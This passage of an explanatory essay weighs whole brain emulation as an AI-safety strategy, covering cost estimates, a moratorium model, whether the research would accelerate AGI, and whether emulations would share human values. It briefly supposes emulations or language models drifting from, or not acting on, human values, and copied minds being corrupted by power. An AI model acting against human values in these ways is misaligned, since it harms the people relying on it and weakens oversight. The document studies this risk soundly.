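The gap with AI is much wider. A language model writes a 2,000-word memo in about 3,000 tokens, or word fragments. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo costs 3 to 9 cents. An emulation working on it for three hours at human speed would cost $120,000, at least a million times as much. Because this comparison assumes that the two memos are equally good, djbinder offers another that does not depend on how long a task takes. The 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading model, or about 200 copies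 of a future model that needed 100 chips per copy.

The number of emulations would also be small. djbinder uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. One per cent of that computing power could run about 20 emulations at the end of 2026 and about 50 at the end of 2027.

Engineers might reduce the cost by distillation, training a smaller neural network to reproduce the emulation's activity. djbinder cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second may be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That is 300 to 1,000 times fewer than djbinder's figure for a detailed emulation, so distillation could in principle bring the price close to that of a living professional. But nobody knows whether a distilled copy would stay faithful over months or years. If it only matched the emulation's outputs, it would be a simulation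 rather than an emulation, and the original reason for expecting it to have human values would no longer apply.

These costs rule out emulations as ordinary workers, but not a few for a special purpose. Running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million, which a government or a large AI company could afford if it needed a copy of a particular trusted person. djbinder answers that the living person could do the job with AI tools for far less. An emulation would need to offer some other advantage, such as the ability to make several copies of the same person.

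### What early spending could achieve

Supporters might accept that emulation will follow AGI and still want to prepare for it, so that the gap is shorter. djbinder estimates how much an extra $100 million would help:

| Years until AGI | Other spending on emulation | Share from the extra $100 million | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the extra money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
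| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The money would save at most about nine days, while spending $1 billion would save roughly two weeks. The estimates are low because djbinder expects AGI to redo most of the earlier work, particularly on how neurons change as they learn.

djbinder then asks when a few days could matter. If companies were free to keep improving AI, emulations would be too late and too expensive anyway. The best case for them is a world that has recognised the danger and agreed to a moratorium on further AI development, during which people build emulations. Extra speed helps if the moratorium would otherwise collapse just before the emulations were ready.

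Suppose that emulations take *T* months to build and that early spending saves Δ months. The moratorium has the same chance, *h*, of collapsing in any month, so the probability that it lasts *t* months is e^(−*ht*). The benefit is the probability that it survives long enough for the faster project but not for the slower one:

gain = e^(−*h*(*T* − Δ)) − e^(−*hT*) ≈ *h*Δ × e^(−*hT*)

The gain is small if the moratorium is very fragile, because it collapses before either project finishes. It is also small if the moratorium is very stable, because both projects finish in time. It is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, which means that the moratorium is expected to last exactly as long as the project. With Δ = 0.3 months and *T* = 12 months:

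largest gain ≈ Δ / (e*T*) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, djbinder uses 0.3%. The memo gives a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree to a moratorium. It also assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points:

0.3% × 1% × 10% = 0.0003%

By this estimate, $100 million would prevent a catastrophe in three worlds out of a million. djbinder considers this a poor use of the money. A first $10 million might be worthwhile, because it would save half as much time for a tenth of the price.

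Uncertainty about the moratorium's stability has little effect on the result. The gain would be 0.2% if people expected it to last three months and 0.4% if they expected five years. The other inputs matter much more because the result rises in proportion to each. If early work saved three months instead of nine days, the largest gain would be about 10%. If the chance of a suitable moratorium were 10% instead of 1%, the final figure would be ten times as high. djbinder has no data for either input and calls the exercise "deliberately very stylized".

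The formula also assumes that AGI already exists and helps to build the emulations, which is why *T* is only 12 months. A pause that began before AGI would be a different case. Emulation might then take 20 years, and AGI would not be there to make the early work obsolete. If a large programme saved two of those years:

largest gain ≈ 2 / (2.718 × 20) ≈ 3.7%

The gain would be this large only if people expected the pause to last about 20 years. If they expected five years, it would fall to about 0.9%. Even so, the possibility of a pause before AGI is probably the best reply to djbinder, because emulation could then arrive before AGI. This reply would also make the value of emulation research depend on an international agreement lasting for decades.

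### Whether the research would help alignment or speed up AGI

Emulation research could affect AI long before anyone completed an emulation. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an early version of this argument. It gives digital people only a small chance of arriving before AGI but says the neuroscience might be useful much sooner, for example through better brain-computer interfaces.

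*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in more detail. It argues that human brains combine intelligence with cooperation, and that this depends on the brain's architecture and how it learns. It considers copying the brain's representations and architecture, training AI systems further on brain data, using neuroscience methods to study the inner workings of AI models, and imitating animals to build robust systems for sensing and movement. Their LessWrong summary, *NeuroAI for AI safety*, describes evaluating seven proposals and the obstacles to each. None of this requires a finished emulation, so djbinder's argument about dates and running costs does not apply to it.

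A map of the brain's reward circuits, which help determine what an animal wants, is one possible early result. Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that nobody has fully mapped these circuits in any mammal. The existing cubic-millimetre samples come from the cortex and leave out the deeper structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. A map might suggest how to design better reward functions, the rules used to score an AI system's behaviour during training. Payne heads E11 Bio and so has an interest in the proposal. djbinder agrees that such findings could arrive well before an emulation, but sees this as a reason to fund neuroscience, since the emulation itself would add little.

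Partial results could also make AI more dangerous. Participants in the 2023 workshop discussed the worry that understanding human thought would speed up AI development, but they did not agree on how serious it was. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the strongest version of this worry. It argues that a true human emulation would be very good for humanity, but that researchers will learn to copy parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it, and AI companies could use those parts. Even an accurate long-term model of one neuron might reveal something about how brains learn. The post predicts that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and that a research programme is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

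Secrecy would be difficult because the project would need many people and many years. Thiergart had also raised the need for confidentiality in 2023. The author argues that researchers also could not easily avoid the dangerous knowledge by leaving out how neurons learn, because an emulation that behaved like a person for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model.

djbinder's estimate of the harm is far smaller. An appendix, written mostly by an AI model, puts neuroscience's contribution to AI progress at about 3% and the extra $100 million at about 7% of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience:

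0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

On these figures, the money would bring AGI forward by less than a day and emulation by up to nine days. The appendix gives a range of 0.2 to 4 days for the AGI speed-up, so even the worst case is smaller than the maximum gain for emulation. However, that gain helps only under a moratorium, while faster AI development affects every possible future.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. djbinder extrapolates from the past, when AI took few ideas from neuroscience. The forum author accepts that history but expects the pattern to change if emulation research begins to succeed. The harm would then increase the closer a programme came to succeeding. That makes djbinder's average a poor guide to an ambitious and successful project, which is the only kind that could deliver an emulation in time.

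McCay (2026), announcing a talk with Michael Bain and Avinash Singh, describes the hypothesis that brain research will lead to AI models that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then build frontier AI, and governments would find it harder to regulate. The speakers leave open whether neurotechnology will advance AI that much.

The type of research probably matters more than whether it is called brain emulation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agreed with it but expected whole-brain connectomics to do more good than harm. The post also allows for this possibility. A wiring map shows which circuits carry signals about reward or social behaviour, without necessarily revealing the rules by which neurons learn. By that reasoning, funders who care about AI risk should prefer maps of reward circuits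 to research on learning rules. But an emulation that can learn needs both, so the third condition of 2023 is easiest to meet for research that would not achieve the original goal by itself.

### Whether an emulation would be aligned by default

The claim that emulations share human values is strongest for an exact copy of a particular person. But the first emulations will probably be generic, as Schons expects. People learn many of their values from experience, so a generic brain without memories might have human drives but no settled convictions.

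Modellers may also fill gaps in the biological data with machine learning. The forum author argues that this weakens the case for safety because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to make it human in the right way. Such a model might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually diverge as its artificial learning rules take over. djbinder fears that early uploads could be "effectively drunk or insane" if the rules for how neurons change were slightly wrong.

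Even a perfect copy might not be trustworthy. Many people have human values and still harm others, and few have ever had as much power as a fast, copyable mind might have. The forum author would accept this risk, given the danger from AGI, but warns that a person who became far more intelligent could be corrupted by power or accidentally damage their own values. djbinder adds that developers can inspect and test a language model's internal states much more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a brain. A language model has also learned a great deal about human values from human writing, but it may not act on them.

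A simple calculation shows how quickly the value drift that Maria Avramidou described in 2024 could happen. Suppose that one emulation in 100 is of a type that leaves twice as many copies as the others in each round of copying. After ten rounds, its share of the population would be:

2^10 / (2^10 + 99) ≈ 91%

At the 2023 workshop, Robin Hanson predicted a world in which most emulations were copies of the most productive people, working long hours for subsistence wages. In such a world, competition would favour willingness to work and be copied over kindness or good judgement, so the typical values of the population could change even if no individual changed its mind.

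But selection can also work in people's favour. Avramidou proposed shaping the environment so that emulations gain more from cooperating with humans than from competing with them, in which case cooperative types would spread. AI systems that companies copy and modify face similar pressures, so drift is not unique to emulations. An emulation has the advantage of starting from known human values, if the copy is accurate.

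According to the Foresight Institute, Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety called brain emulation an "easy case" for AI welfare, because something so similar to a human is a strong candidate for consciousness and moral consideration. Using emulations of trusted people as permanent AI supervisors would then raise questions about consent and working conditions. Creating such a supervisor would also require a volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain.

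Drift through copying is mainly a problem for later, when emulations are cheap. If emulations cost $40,000 an hour and only a few dozen existed, their owners would decide about each copy individually. Errors in the models would be a more immediate danger than natural selection, and governments could set rules on copying before there was much competition.
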